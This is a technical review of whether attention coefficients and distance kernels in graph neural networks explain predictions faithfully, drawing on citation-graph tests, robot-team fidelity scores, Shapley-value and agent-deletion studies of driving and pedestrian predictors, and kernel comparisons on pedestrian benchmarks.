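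The test may also contribute to the gap. Setting a raw score to zero weakens a link only if the score was positive. Suppose a node in GATv2 has three links with scores of −3, 0 and 0. Setting the first score to zero raises that link's coefficient from 0.02 to 0.33. In the original GAT, LeakyReLU comes last and shrinks −3 to −0.6 (with a slope of 0.2), so the coefficient rises only from 0.22 to 0.33. In GATv2, the test may therefore strengthen some of the links it is supposed to weaken, which would lower the correlation.

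This can't be the whole explanation, because one version of SuperGAT, another attention network that Shin and colleagues tested, also shrinks negative scores, but its correlation on Cora was just 0.13. Repeating the test with links removed outright and the remaining weights rescaled would help separate the two explanations.

GATv2 looks far better on another measure from Shin and colleagues, which tests whether the scores identify the links that change the predicted class when dampened. For GATv2 on Cora, the AUROC was 0.96 with GAtt and 0.62 with averaging. The two results are compatible because AUROC measures only whether these links rank above the rest, while the correlation depends on the size of the effect for every link. An engineer could use such scores to shortlist links for testing, but a score of 0.4 does not necessarily mean twice the influence of 0.2. Even the shortlist may depend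 a good deal on the links' positions in the graph.

### Comparison with post-hoc explainers

Shin and colleagues also used two artificial graphs in which the relevant links are known. BA-Shapes attaches small house-shaped groups of nodes to a random graph. The network classifies each node's position in a house, and the house's links count as the correct explanation. In Infection, the network predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them.

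The table gives the AUROC for finding the correct links in three-layer networks, for GAtt, averaging and five of the seven post-hoc explainers compared. Saliency uses the gradient of the output, and integrated gradients adds up gradients from a blank input to the real one. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of links and features behind the prediction, PGExplainer trains a second network to pick out links, and FastDnX explains a simpler copy of the network.

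| Method | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| Averaged coefficients | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Saliency | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.963 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.947 | 0.523 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.717 | 0.500 | 0.818 |
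| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.992 | 0.506 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

GAtt is the only method that does well in all four columns. It is also fairly fast. It took about 15 minutes for 10,000 nodes of the Arxiv graph, compared with more than 8 hours for GNNExplainer and nearly 15 hours for PGExplainer, although saliency took only 4 minutes. Anyone who argues that attention is hard to explain needs to account for this result, at least for networks with several layers and one head.

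On Infection, GATv2 classified more test nodes correctly than GAT (99.9% against 92.7%), but GAtt identified the infection path more accurately in GAT. On BA-Shapes, a network can classify a node in a house without using all of the house's links, so the score measures agreement with the designer's answer more than faithfulness to the network.

### From citation graphs to crowds

A citation graph differs from a crowd in almost every way that matters here. Its nodes are documents described mostly by their words, its links don't change from moment to moment, and linked papers usually belong to the same class. A model of a citation graph predicts a class, so a test can measure the drop in its confidence. A pedestrian model predicts a path, so the natural measure is how far the path moves, in metres.

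Many crowd models also link everyone in the scene to everyone else. Shin and colleagues note that in a fully connected network every link appears in every layer, so the tree no longer favours nearby nodes, and they exclude such networks from their study. GAtt's products could still capture an influence that passes through a third pedestrian, but there is little reason to expect a correlation of 0.85 to carry over.

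The test of GAtt closest to a social setting used records of hospital contacts, where a network had to tell doctors from nurses by their connections. GAtt had an AUROC of 0.60 for finding links that change the prediction, compared with 0.57 for averaging and 0.49 for random scores. On a dataset of molecules, GAtt reached 0.87.

### Whether the coefficients stay the same

An explanation is of little use to an engineer if a trivial change to the scene changes it completely. In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested for this by adding 20 nodes and 20 random links to large graphs. They chose the new nodes' features to disturb the network as much as possible, which is a harsher test than ordinary noise.

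On a graph of Amazon products, the attention coefficients of a GAT shifted about five times as much as those of the modified network that Hu and colleagues propose. But the GAT's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, also fell from 0.82 to 0.24, and a faithful explanation should change when the predictions change that much. The shift is therefore evidence that the GAT is fragile, but it doesn't show that the coefficients are an unfaithful explanation of what the network does.

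The deletion test by Hu and colleagues is more informative about faithfulness. On the original product graph, they deleted up to half of the links in steps. For each further 10% of links deleted, the GAT lost about 13 percentage points of its correct predictions when the links with the highest coefficients went first, and about 4 points when those with the lowest went first. Most of their GATs had one layer, so these needed no correction for paths. After the attack, deleting the links with the lowest coefficients improved the predictions. Those links must have been harming the predictions despite their small weights, perhaps because the attack had given some nodes very unusual messages.

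Hu and colleagues make attention more stable by training it to keep roughly the same top-ranked links, and the same predictions, when they add noise to the weights. This raised the training time from about 30 to 60 seconds on the product graph, and from 2 to 20 minutes on a citation graph with 169,343 papers. They write that the method needs at most 150% of the original memory, but they report a rise from about 4,000 to 16,000 MiB on the citation graph. These results give some support to the claim that explainable attention takes more resources to train, though the extra time and memory go to the stabilising and not to attention itself.

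Stability is also a weak requirement on its own, since an all-ones kernel meets it perfectly.

Hu and colleagues trained with five random seeds and averaged the results, but did not compare the coefficients across seeds. The star-graph experiments by Neumeier and colleagues remain better evidence on whether coefficients agree from one seed to another.

### Masking parts of a street

*Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models* (Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze, 2023) tests SEM-GAT, a network built for autonomous vehicles. SEM-GAT estimates how a vehicle has moved between two lidar scans, which record the surroundings as a cloud of points. It pairs points from one scan with points from the next and uses its attention weights as confidence scores for the pairs. A standard calculation then finds the rotation and shift that best fit the weighted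 pairs.

Panagiotaki and colleagues ranked the types of object in the scene by average attention. Poles or pavements ranked first in towns and in the countryside, and fences ranked first on a motorway, which had neither. They then masked one type of object at a time and measured how far the attention distribution shifted and how much the error in the vehicle's estimated movement changed. They report a strong linear relation between these two changes across 11 drives, but give no coefficient, and take the relation as proof that the weights indicate importance.

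"Proof" is too strong a word for this result, because masking a kind of object that has many points will tend to shift the attention more and affect the estimate more, whether or not the weights are informative. Panagiotaki and colleagues recognise this problem for large masks, and rely on single kinds of object because these contain few points. Masking the same number of randomly chosen points would have been a better control. The error measure adds degrees of rotation to metres of displacement, so the strength of the relation between attention shift and error depends on the units.

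The result is still encouraging for this type of network, because its attention weights are used directly in the final calculation. However, the nodes are points on objects, and some objects, such as lamp posts, do not react to the vehicle as a pedestrian would.

### Altered inputs can be unlike anything in training

All these tests share a weakness, which researchers call the out-of-distribution problem. A network learns to handle the inputs and weights that occur in training, and its response to very different ones may not reflect its normal behaviour. A large change in the output might mean that the altered link mattered, or only that nothing similar occurred in training.

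Small choices in the test can change the result. In the earlier example with neighbours A, B and C, removing A and rescaling the other weights raised the output from 1.40 to 1.73. Setting A's weight to zero without rescaling the others lowers it to 0.95. Serrano and Smith rescale because the weighted sum would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training. Shin and colleagues alter the score before the softmax for a similar reason. Both methods keep the weights summing to one, but neither guarantees that the network would produce those weights for that input.

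Training a new network on the altered inputs, as Schmidt and colleagues did, avoids the problem, but the result then describes the new network.

Kernel models are no easier to test by altering weights. With an inverse-distance kernel, a neighbour 1 metre away always has a raw weight of 1, so setting that weight to zero without moving the neighbour creates a combination of weight and position that never occurred in training.

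Removing the whole person is usually safer, since a crowd with one person fewer is still an ordinary crowd. The same reasoning favours removing whole robots when computing fidelity scores for robot teams. But the recording still contains other people's reactions to whoever was removed. If a pedestrian stepped aside for someone during the 3.2 seconds of input, the sidestep remains after that person is deleted. The model may then predict a turn, and the predicted path may change for a reason that has little to do with how much the model relied on the removed person.

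## Tests that remove agents from driving, crowd and robot-team models

Removing an agent from a model's input tests whether the prediction depended on that agent. The test works equally well for attention and kernels because it doesn't depend on how the model weighs neighbours. Researchers have compared attention weights directly with the effects of removal in robot teams, but in models of pedestrians, basketball players and traffic they have mostly tested only whether the model uses neighbours at all.

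### Attention in teams of three to five robots

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained policies, the networks that choose each robot's actions, for teams of 3, 4 and 5 simulated robots. Each policy had one GATv2 layer, through which every robot received messages from all its teammates and from itself. There were three tasks:

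- In navigation, each robot has to reach its own goal without hitting the others.
- In passage, the team has to get through a narrow gap in a wall and return to formation on the other side.
- In discovery, at least two robots have to meet at a landmark that they can sense only from nearby.

The robots cannot see each other, so they know about their teammates only through messages. With a single layer, cutting a robot's link to a teammate removes everything it currently knows about that teammate. GAtt would also give the same scores as raw attention, because there is only one layer.

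The researchers compared three ways of explaining a policy's output. The simplest uses the attention coefficients as they are. GraphMask keeps or drops each link to find the smallest set that leaves the output close to the original. GNNExplainer gives each link a value between 0 and 1.

### Positive fidelity, negative fidelity and unfaithfulness

Let $F(G)$ be the policy's output with all its links, $G_S$ the links that the explanation picks out, and $G \setminus G_S$ the remaining links. The two fidelity scores are

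$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)|$$

Positive fidelity is how much the output changes when the explanation's links are removed, and negative fidelity is how much it changes when only those links remain. A good explanation has high positive fidelity and low negative fidelity. Delta fidelity is positive fidelity minus negative fidelity.

In the earlier example with neighbours A, B and C, the output was 1.40. If an explanation consists of A and B, keeping only those two gives an output of 1.00, so negative fidelity is 0.40. Removing both gives 5, so positive fidelity is 3.60 and delta fidelity is 3.20. An explanation consisting only of C has a delta fidelity of −3.20.

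Attention coefficients can be fractions, so a link with a coefficient of 0.7 counts as 0.7 in the explanation and 0.3 in the remainder. The policy was never trained on such partly masked messages, so the out-of-distribution objection applies here too.

Unfaithfulness compares the policy's action probabilities with all links and with only the explanation's links:

$$1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(F(G)\,\|\,F(G_S))\big)$$

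The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 0 if the explanation's links reproduce the original probabilities exactly, and it approaches 1 as the difference grows.

None of these scores penalises an explanation for being too large. Keeping every link gives perfect negative fidelity and unfaithfulness scores without identifying any teammate as important. Attention coefficients sum to one for each robot, so they cannot score better this way, but the comparison may favour an explainer that keeps many links.

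### Before and after a penalty on spread-out attention

Kailas and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each condition and plotted the scores but did not report the values. In policies trained normally, GNNExplainer tended to have the highest delta fidelity, followed by raw attention and then GraphMask, which also tended to be the most unfaithful. Attention was marginally more faithful than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and less faithful in the other four.

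On one of the two measures, raw attention did about as well as a dedicated explainer that needs a separate search. This is evidence against the claim that attention is hard to explain, at least for a single layer and a small team. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison had included random or equal weights.

The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the entropy of the attention coefficients:

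$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

Entropy is high when attention is spread out. Four equal coefficients have an entropy of 1.39, while coefficients of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59. The penalty therefore encourages each robot to concentrate its attention on a few messages.

With the penalty, raw attention became the best of the three methods on both delta fidelity and unfaithfulness. GraphMask became more faithful, but its delta fidelity did not improve. The results for GNNExplainer were mixed. When the researchers ran the navigation policies on teams with up to three more robots than in training, attention gradually lost its lead over GNNExplainer.

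### The theoretical argument for the penalty

The argument concerns the distance between the attention coefficients and their complement, $1 - \alpha_{ij}$. For a team of $N$ robots, this distance is

$$D = \sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{ij} - (1 - \alpha_{ij})| = \sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$$

$D$ ranges from $N^2 - 2N$, when all coefficients are equal and entropy is highest, to $N^2$, when each robot puts all its weight on one message and entropy is lowest. For four robots, the range is 8 to 16. Kailas and colleagues conclude that reducing entropy separates the explanation from its complement, and they expect this to improve both fidelity scores.

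This doesn't quite follow, because $D$ stays at its minimum until some coefficient exceeds 0.5. In a team of three, a robot with coefficients of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 has an entropy of 1.00 and adds 1.2 to $D$. If training changes them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the entropy falls to 0.69, but the robot adds only 1.0 to $D$, the same as with equal coefficients. $D$ also ignores the content of the messages, so the link from $D$ to fidelity is a hypothesis, and the penalty has stronger support from the experiments than from the theory.

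There is a simpler reason to expect the penalty to work. If a robot puts all its weight on one message, keeping only that link leaves the layer's output unchanged, so negative fidelity is zero. The coefficients then describe the layer accurately, but the penalty has changed the policy that training produces. An engineer can't add the penalty after a crash to explain what the robot did. The penalty is also lowest when every robot ignores the others, so only the task keeps the robots communicating.

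### What the penalty did to task performance

Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss in performance. The table gives the average reward and the success rate. The success rate is the share of robots that reached their goals or, for discovery, the share of episodes in which the team found the landmark.

| Task and team size | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty | Success, no penalty | Success, penalty |
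|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 | 2.32 | 2.29 | 99% | 99% |
| Navigation, 4 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 96% | 94% |
| Navigation, 5 | 4.75 | 4.64 | 80% | 90% |
| Passage, 3 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Passage, 4 | 44.5 | 32.1 | 69% | 100% |
| Passage, 5 | 37.9 | 33.2 | 91% | 99% |
| Discovery, 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 92% | 87% |
| Discovery, 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 99% | 95% |
| Discovery, 5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 92% | 95% |

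That description fits most rows. The main exception is passage with four robots, where the reward fell by 28% even though more robots reached their goals. The share of episodes without a collision between robots also fell, from 58% to 32%. In discovery, teams of four took an average of 135 steps instead of 95, although the times varied widely between episodes. The performance lost by making attention easier to interpret seems small here, but it isn't always zero.

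All the policies were trained by reinforcement learning, in which the robots learn from rewards, on teams of at most five. Each robot therefore had messages from at most four teammates to choose between during training, far fewer than a pedestrian would have in a model of a busy station.

### Measuring each neighbour's contribution to accuracy

A neighbour can change a prediction without improving it, so *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) measures improvement. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among players. Here the players are the model's inputs (the target agent's own past path and each of its neighbours), and the total is the model's accuracy.

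Shapley values split the credit between neighbours that supply the same information. Suppose a model's error is 0.50 metres without neighbours, and 0.40 metres with A, with B or with both. As in the earlier example, removing them one at a time would miss their contribution. The Shapley calculation adds the neighbours in every order and averages the reduction in error that each one brings. The first neighbour added reduces the error by 0.10 metres and the second doesn't change it, so each gets a value of 0.05 metres, and the two values sum to the total improvement.

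For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where $v(S)$ is minus the model's error when it receives only the inputs in $S$. A positive value means that the input improves the prediction on average. The exact calculation is expensive, because 15 inputs already have 32,768 subsets.

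To remove a neighbour, Makansi and colleagues cut its link to the target agent. To remove the target's own past, they replaced it with the path of someone standing still. They summarised each dataset with a social interaction score, which takes the highest Shapley value among the neighbours in each scene and averages it over scenes:

$$\text{social interaction score} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \phi_j\big]$$

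The score is the maximum of the neighbours' contributions because usually only a few neighbours affect the target. A score near zero means that even the most helpful neighbour barely improved the prediction. As a check, the test also included a random agent from another scene or time, which should contribute nothing.

Taking the maximum hides neighbours that increase the error. If one neighbour reduces the error by 0.02 metres and another increases it by 0.30 metres, the scene's score is still 0.02.

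### Pedestrians and traffic compared with basketball

The researchers computed these scores for two existing predictors, Trajectron++ and PECNet, and for Trajectron++Edge, their own variant with a separate link for each neighbour. They used ETH-UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset (people and vehicles filmed from above on a university campus) and nuScenes (city driving). On all three datasets, the target's own past contributed by far the most, and the social interaction score was close to zero. A random agent contributed about as much as a real neighbour.

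The results were different on SportVU, which tracks professional basketball players and the ball. Neighbours improved the predictions, and real neighbours helped much more than random ones. The table shows ADE and FDE for the best of each model's predicted paths. The datasets use different scales, so only the two columns within each row are comparable.

| Model and data | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
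|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, ETH-UCY | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.31 / 0.52 |
| Trajectron++, Stanford drone data | 1.35 / 2.05 | 1.35 / 2.07 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.77 |
| Trajectron++, SportVU | 4.86 / 5.31 | 6.62 / 8.98 |
| Trajectron++Edge, SportVU | 4.78 / 5.22 | 7.49 / 11.18 |

The basketball result shows that these architectures can learn to use neighbours when that improves their predictions. Their failure to learn this on the other datasets is probably due in large part to the data, since most pedestrians can follow their own course for a few seconds without reacting to anyone.

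Makansi and colleagues warn that a neighbour with a small Shapley value may still have influenced the real agent, because the model may have failed to learn that influence. A large value doesn't prove influence either, as the earlier case of two cars braking for the same red light shows.

### What the test showed for a kernel model

Social-STGCNN had an ADE of 0.45 metres and an FDE of 0.76 metres on ETH-UCY, and removing all the neighbours changed neither figure. This seriously weakens the claim that its kernel makes it interpretable. The nearest person's weight can be calculated, but it doesn't help explain a prediction if the neighbours contribute nothing to it.

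Social-STGCNN's negative log-likelihood was slightly better with neighbours (−1.05) than without (−0.95). This measure is lower when a model gives more probability to what actually happened, so the neighbours slightly improved the predicted distribution of paths, even though they did not make the model's best guesses more accurate.

Equal average errors also don't prove that individual predictions stayed the same, because removing the neighbours could have improved some and worsened others by the same amount. Makansi and colleagues plot Shapley values for the other models but give only dataset averages for Social-STGCNN, so this remains possible. Replacing the kernel with all ones is a complementary test that keeps the neighbours and removes only the geometry.

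Trajectron++, which has no such kernel, also barely used information about neighbouring agents on the same data, so none of this is evidence for attention.

### Deleting road users whom people judged irrelevant

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people which road users influenced a self-driving car in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Five people labelled each 20-second scene, marking every agent whose presence would change how a human driver behaved. The researchers called an agent causal if at least one of the five marked it.

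On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were causal. These agents averaged 28.4 metres from the car, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents, so distance helps predict which agents are causal. Cyclists were also more likely to be causal than vehicles or pedestrians, a difference that an inverse-distance kernel would not capture.

The researchers then deleted agents from the input of trained models and measured the absolute change in error in each scene. The error was the ADE of the best of six predicted paths for the car. The table gives the average change in metres for models trained to predict only the car. SceneTransformer and Wayformer use attention, while MultiPath++ is based on a recurrent network.

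| Agents deleted | MultiPath++ | SceneTransformer | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.153 | 0.068 | 0.122 |
| All non-causal agents | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.101 |
| As many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | 0.062 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| All stationary agents | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

In most scenes the error changed by 0.1 metres or less, but in a small share it changed by more than 1 metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres. Deleting agents that have no influence on the car would not affect an ideal model. The recurrent model was at least as sensitive to the deletions as the two attention models, so the problem is not specific to attention.

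These results also show that average errors can be misleading. Deleting the non-causal agents raised MultiPath++'s average error by only 0.019 metres, from 0.376 to 0.395. But the error in individual scenes changed by 0.141 metres on average, and in 43% of scenes it fell. Increases and decreases that cancel out could also explain why Social-STGCNN's errors did not change.

### Why a model may rely on an irrelevant car

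Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the large changes may occur because the models memorised accidental patterns in the training data, or because nearly empty roads were rare in it. They also suggest that the models may use other vehicles to work out where the road goes, despite receiving a map. In one scene, deleting the non-causal agents made MultiPath++ predict a right turn in the middle of a straight road.

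A row of parked cars can help a model predict a path without influencing the driver. If the model gave those cars high attention coefficients, the coefficients would be faithful to the model but disagree with the human labels.

The labels also have weaknesses. Of the agents labeled causal, 24% were marked by only one of the five people. The instructions asked people to include an agent when in doubt, which makes the non-causal group more reliable but the causal group less so. People also did not have to trace chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars they needed to mark only the one directly in front.

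Rahimi and colleagues object that the labels therefore miss indirect influence. They also point out that people judged the agents one by one, whereas the main test deletes all non-causal agents together. Several agents can matter jointly even if none matters alone, as their simulated crowds showed. The third row of the table is consistent with this objection, since deleting fewer non-causal agents had a much smaller effect. But that result would also be consistent with the models simply reacting to an unusually empty scene.

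When a test deletes causal agents, the recorded path is no longer the right answer for the altered scene, because it includes the driver's reactions to those agents. A change in error then shows that the model relied on the deleted agents, but not whether its new prediction is good.

### Which road users newer predictors rely on

Recent driving models use their neighbours more than the 2021 results suggest. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for five predictors, then compared the error with all neighbours, with only the neighbours that had improved the prediction, and with no neighbours. The table gives the ADE of the best predicted path, averaged over several training runs.

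| Model and data | All neighbours | Only helpful neighbours | No neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop, Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Removing all neighbours raised the error by 6% to 8% on nuScenes and by 24% to 28% on Waymo. For BeTop, which predicts two agents together, Jost and colleagues kept both agents and removed the rest. They conclude that helpful and harmful neighbours nearly cancel out. This fits QEANet reasonably well, but not MTR or EDA, where removing the harmful neighbours reduced the error by less than 1%.

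The middle column also somewhat overstates the benefit of selecting neighbours. The researchers needed the true future path to identify the helpful ones, and choosing them after the fact would reduce the error even if their contributions were partly noise. The column therefore doesn't show that a better model could have picked the same neighbours in advance.

More worryingly, when the researchers trained five QEANets from different random seeds, the networks differed about as much as they would by chance in which neighbours helped. A single trained QEANet was consistent when its predictions were repeated with different seeds. As with the star-graph networks, an explanation of one trained model may therefore not apply to another. A fixed kernel would have had the same weights in all five networks, so its weights could not have revealed these differences.

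Jost and colleagues also compared MTR's Shapley values with the labels from Roelofs and colleagues. Causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the prediction, and non-causal agents followed the chance pattern. Jost and colleagues take this to mean that MTR does not prioritise the agents that matter.

The deletion test suggests a more favorable view of the models than the Shapley comparison does. Deleting the causal agents changed MTR's error by an average of 61.7% of its original value, compared with 12.7% for the non-causal agents, even though there are usually far fewer causal agents. For EDA, the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%. The Shapley comparison counts whether an agent helped, while the deletion test measures how much the error changed, so the results are compatible if the models rely heavily on causal agents but often predict less accurately because of them.

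### Attention trained to ignore irrelevant agents

*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) introduces CRiTIC, a model designed to make attention follow influence more closely. A separate network within it estimates whether each agent influences each of the others. CRiTIC multiplies the attention coefficients by these estimates, and a training penalty keeps the number of active links between agents small.

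The researchers compared the estimated links with the human labels using the area under the precision-recall curve. CRiTIC scored 0.373, where a perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking would score about 0.13 if 13% of agents were causal, so the network had learned something about influence. However, its links still poorly predict which agents people consider important.

CRiTIC was less sensitive to irrelevant agents than MTR, the model it builds on. In the version that kept about 4% of the links, deleting the non-causal agents changed the error by 9.9% on average, compared with 21.5% for MTR. However, its error on the original scenes was higher than MTR's, at 0.389 metres compared with 0.339. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model that ignored every neighbour would pass this test perfectly. Robustness to irrelevant agents is therefore worth little unless the model also responds to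 relevant ones.

### Recent pedestrian models

For pedestrians, whether neighbours help still depends on the data and the model. *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports results for two versions of its network on JTA, a dataset of simulated pedestrians. The version that uses everyone's paths has an ADE of 1.02 and an FDE of 2.03, while the version that uses only the target's path has an ADE of 1.35 and an FDE of 2.94. The two networks were trained separately, so, as with the test by Schmidt and colleagues, the comparison doesn't show which neighbours the first network relied on.

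Researchers still present attention maps as explanations without testing them by removing agents. *VISTA* (2025), a pedestrian predictor, describes a scene in which pedestrian 1 at first attends about equally to the people nearby. The weight then shifts towards pedestrian 1's own features and towards pedestrian 10, the only person on a plausible collision course. According to the paper, this shift "provides a clear rationale for each prediction". That account is plausible, but the prediction might have been the same without pedestrian 10.

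*What Do They See?* (2026) describes a measurement that could settle such cases, although the paper applies it to a camera-based driving model. The method removes one object at a time from the image, averages the model's sampled paths before and after, and ranks the objects by the distance between the two averages. Unlike a change in error, this distance does not depend on what the driver actually did. However, averaging can hide a change. If removing an object turns a confident prediction of going straight into an even split between left and right, the average path may hardly move.

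In the scene from *VISTA*, the test would delete each other pedestrian in turn and measure how far pedestrian 1's predicted path moved. If deleting pedestrian 10 moved it most, the attention map would have correctly identified the pedestrian with the most influence on the prediction. Jost and colleagues had trained predictors and removal effects for each agent, but they did not compare attention with Shapley values. They cited Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention as a reason to use Shapley values.

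## Accuracy and cost measured on pedestrian benchmarks

If a kernel captures how pedestrians affect each other, a network that uses it should predict better than the same network without it. The cleanest test changes only the weights. Few papers report this test, and most of the differences in their results are so small that a second training run might reverse them.

In this section, a pair such as 0.44/0.75 gives ADE and then FDE, for the best of 20 samples unless the text says otherwise.

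### Five kernels in one network

Mohamed and colleagues trained Social-STGCNN with each of their five kernels and averaged the errors over the five scenes.

| Kernel | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse distance | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| All ones | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Distance | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Exponential decay | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Inverse distance with ε | 0.48 | 0.88 |

Inverse distance did best on both measures, but the other three distance formulas had a larger final error than the all-ones weighting, which uses no geometry. Plain distance, which favours the people farthest away, had the same final error as exponential decay, which favours the nearest. The table is much stronger evidence for inverse distance than for geometry in general.

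The last row is puzzling because the two inverse-distance formulas give almost the same weights unless the distance is close to zero, yet their final errors differ by 0.13 metres, the largest gap in the table. The gap could be chance, since the paper gives one figure per kernel and no spread over repeated training runs. It could also come from the self-link, because a person's distance to themselves is zero. If the program applies the kernel there too, an ε of 0.01 gives the person's own features a raw weight of about 100 and leaves a neighbour 1 metre away with about 1% of the total.

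A third possibility is that the kernel uses velocities, as *Attentional-GCNN* and *Higher order Relational Reasoning for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* both state. The two formulas would then treat every pair of stationary people very differently, and the figure of 0.44/0.75 would not be evidence about distance.

Changing the kernel also changes how much a pedestrian's own features count. In a frame with 15 people, the all-ones kernel gives those features a weight of 0.07. Inverse distance may do better partly because it preserves more of the pedestrian's own path. That can't be the whole explanation, because exponential decay usually preserves even more and did worse. A better test would hold the pedestrian's own weight fixed and vary only the neighbours' weights.

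Inverse distance had another advantage because Mohamed and colleagues used it in all their other experiments, including the search for the best number of layers. The other kernels were therefore tested in a design chosen for inverse distance. The search also showed that adding two convolution layers could change the result as much as replacing the kernel. With one graph layer followed by 1, 3, 5 or 7 convolution layers, the final error was 0.78, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.87, respectively.

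### Eight more variants

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado trained the same architecture with four neighbourhoods and two kernels. The table gives their averages over the five scenes. It also uses their names for the neighbourhoods, but the rules printed in their paper for "in view" and "approaching" select different people than the names suggest.

| Neighbourhood | Inverse distance | Exponential decay |
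|---|---|---|
| In view | 0.43/0.73 | 0.51/0.88 |
| In view and within 5 m | 0.44/0.80 | 0.47/0.80 |
| Approaching | 0.46/0.75 | 0.47/0.74 |
| In view and approaching | 0.44/0.77 | 0.47/0.81 |

The best variant beat Social-STGCNN by 1 centimetre in ADE and 2 centimetres in FDE. None of the other seven had a lower ADE than Social-STGCNN, and only one had a lower FDE. Again there is only one figure per variant and no spread over training runs, so it is unclear whether even the 2-centimetre difference is due to chance.

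The 5-metre limit raised the average final error from 0.73 to 0.80 with the inverse-distance kernel but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.80 with exponential decay. The drop is surprising because exponential decay already gives anyone beyond 5 metres a raw weight below 0.01. On ZARA2, removing those weights apparently reduced the ADE from 0.43 to 0.27.

Chance or the normalisation could also explain this. The matrix that Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado print is a graph Laplacian without self-links. With that matrix, two people who are alone and 6 metres apart give each other's messages a weight of −1, the same as at 1 metre, because the normalisation cancels the raw weight. A distance limit could therefore matter a good deal for isolated people. Training each variant from several random starts would help settle the question.

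The best rule also changes from scene to scene. "In view" with inverse distance had the lowest errors on ETH, "approaching" with exponential decay on HOTEL, and "in view and within 5 m" with exponential decay on ZARA2. On UNIV, none of the eight variants matched the original Social-STGCNN. Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado suggest that different rules may suit different settings. This is plausible, but someone deploying a robot in a new square has to pick a rule before seeing the errors there.

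### Most of the improvement comes from one scene

Three papers change the weights in Social-STGCNN and report better averages than the original, each with its largest gain on the HOTEL scene. The table lists HOTEL separately from the average of the other four scenes, which is calculated from the published scores. HighGraph, the model from *Higher order Relational Reasoning for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, also changes the graph layer.

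| Model | HOTEL | Average of the other four scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.49/0.85 | 0.430/0.728 |
| In view, inverse distance | 0.41/0.63 | 0.435/0.758 |
| Attentional-GCNN | 0.31/0.41 | 0.423/0.725 |
| HighGraph in Social-STGCNN | 0.31/0.40 | 0.405/0.643 |

When the HOTEL scene is excluded, the best variant from Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado is slightly worse than Social-STGCNN, and Attentional-GCNN is about equal to Social-STGCNN. Only HighGraph is still clearly better than Social-STGCNN.

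HOTEL is an odd scene for demonstrating a better model of interaction. *Attention-aware Social Graph Transformer Networks for Stochastic Trajectory Prediction* describes its paths as mostly straight and its crowd as sparse. Straight-line extrapolation has errors of 0.39/0.72 with one prediction, while Social-STGCNN has errors of 0.49/0.85 with the best of 20 predictions. Social-STGCNN seems to do unusually badly on this easy scene, so a later model could improve on it a lot without learning anything about how people react to each other.

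The rules that helped on HOTEL also give weight to different pedestrians. The "in view" rule, as printed, keeps people who are walking in roughly the same direction, while HighGraph's kernel gives a weight of zero to two people on parallel paths. The HighGraph paper offers another explanation for its gain, that the training data for HOTEL contain enough interactions to learn from. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why straight-line prediction did so well.

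### The comparison with Social-BiGAT

Social-BiGAT has errors of 0.48/1.00 on ETH-UCY, compared with 0.44/0.75 for Social-STGCNN. This gap is weak evidence against attention because the two models differ in almost everything else. Social-BiGAT processes each path with a recurrent network, then uses the graph to combine the results. It trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish predicted paths from real ones. Social-STGCNN applies its graph to the paths from the start, uses convolutions over time, and trains by maximising the probability of the true path.

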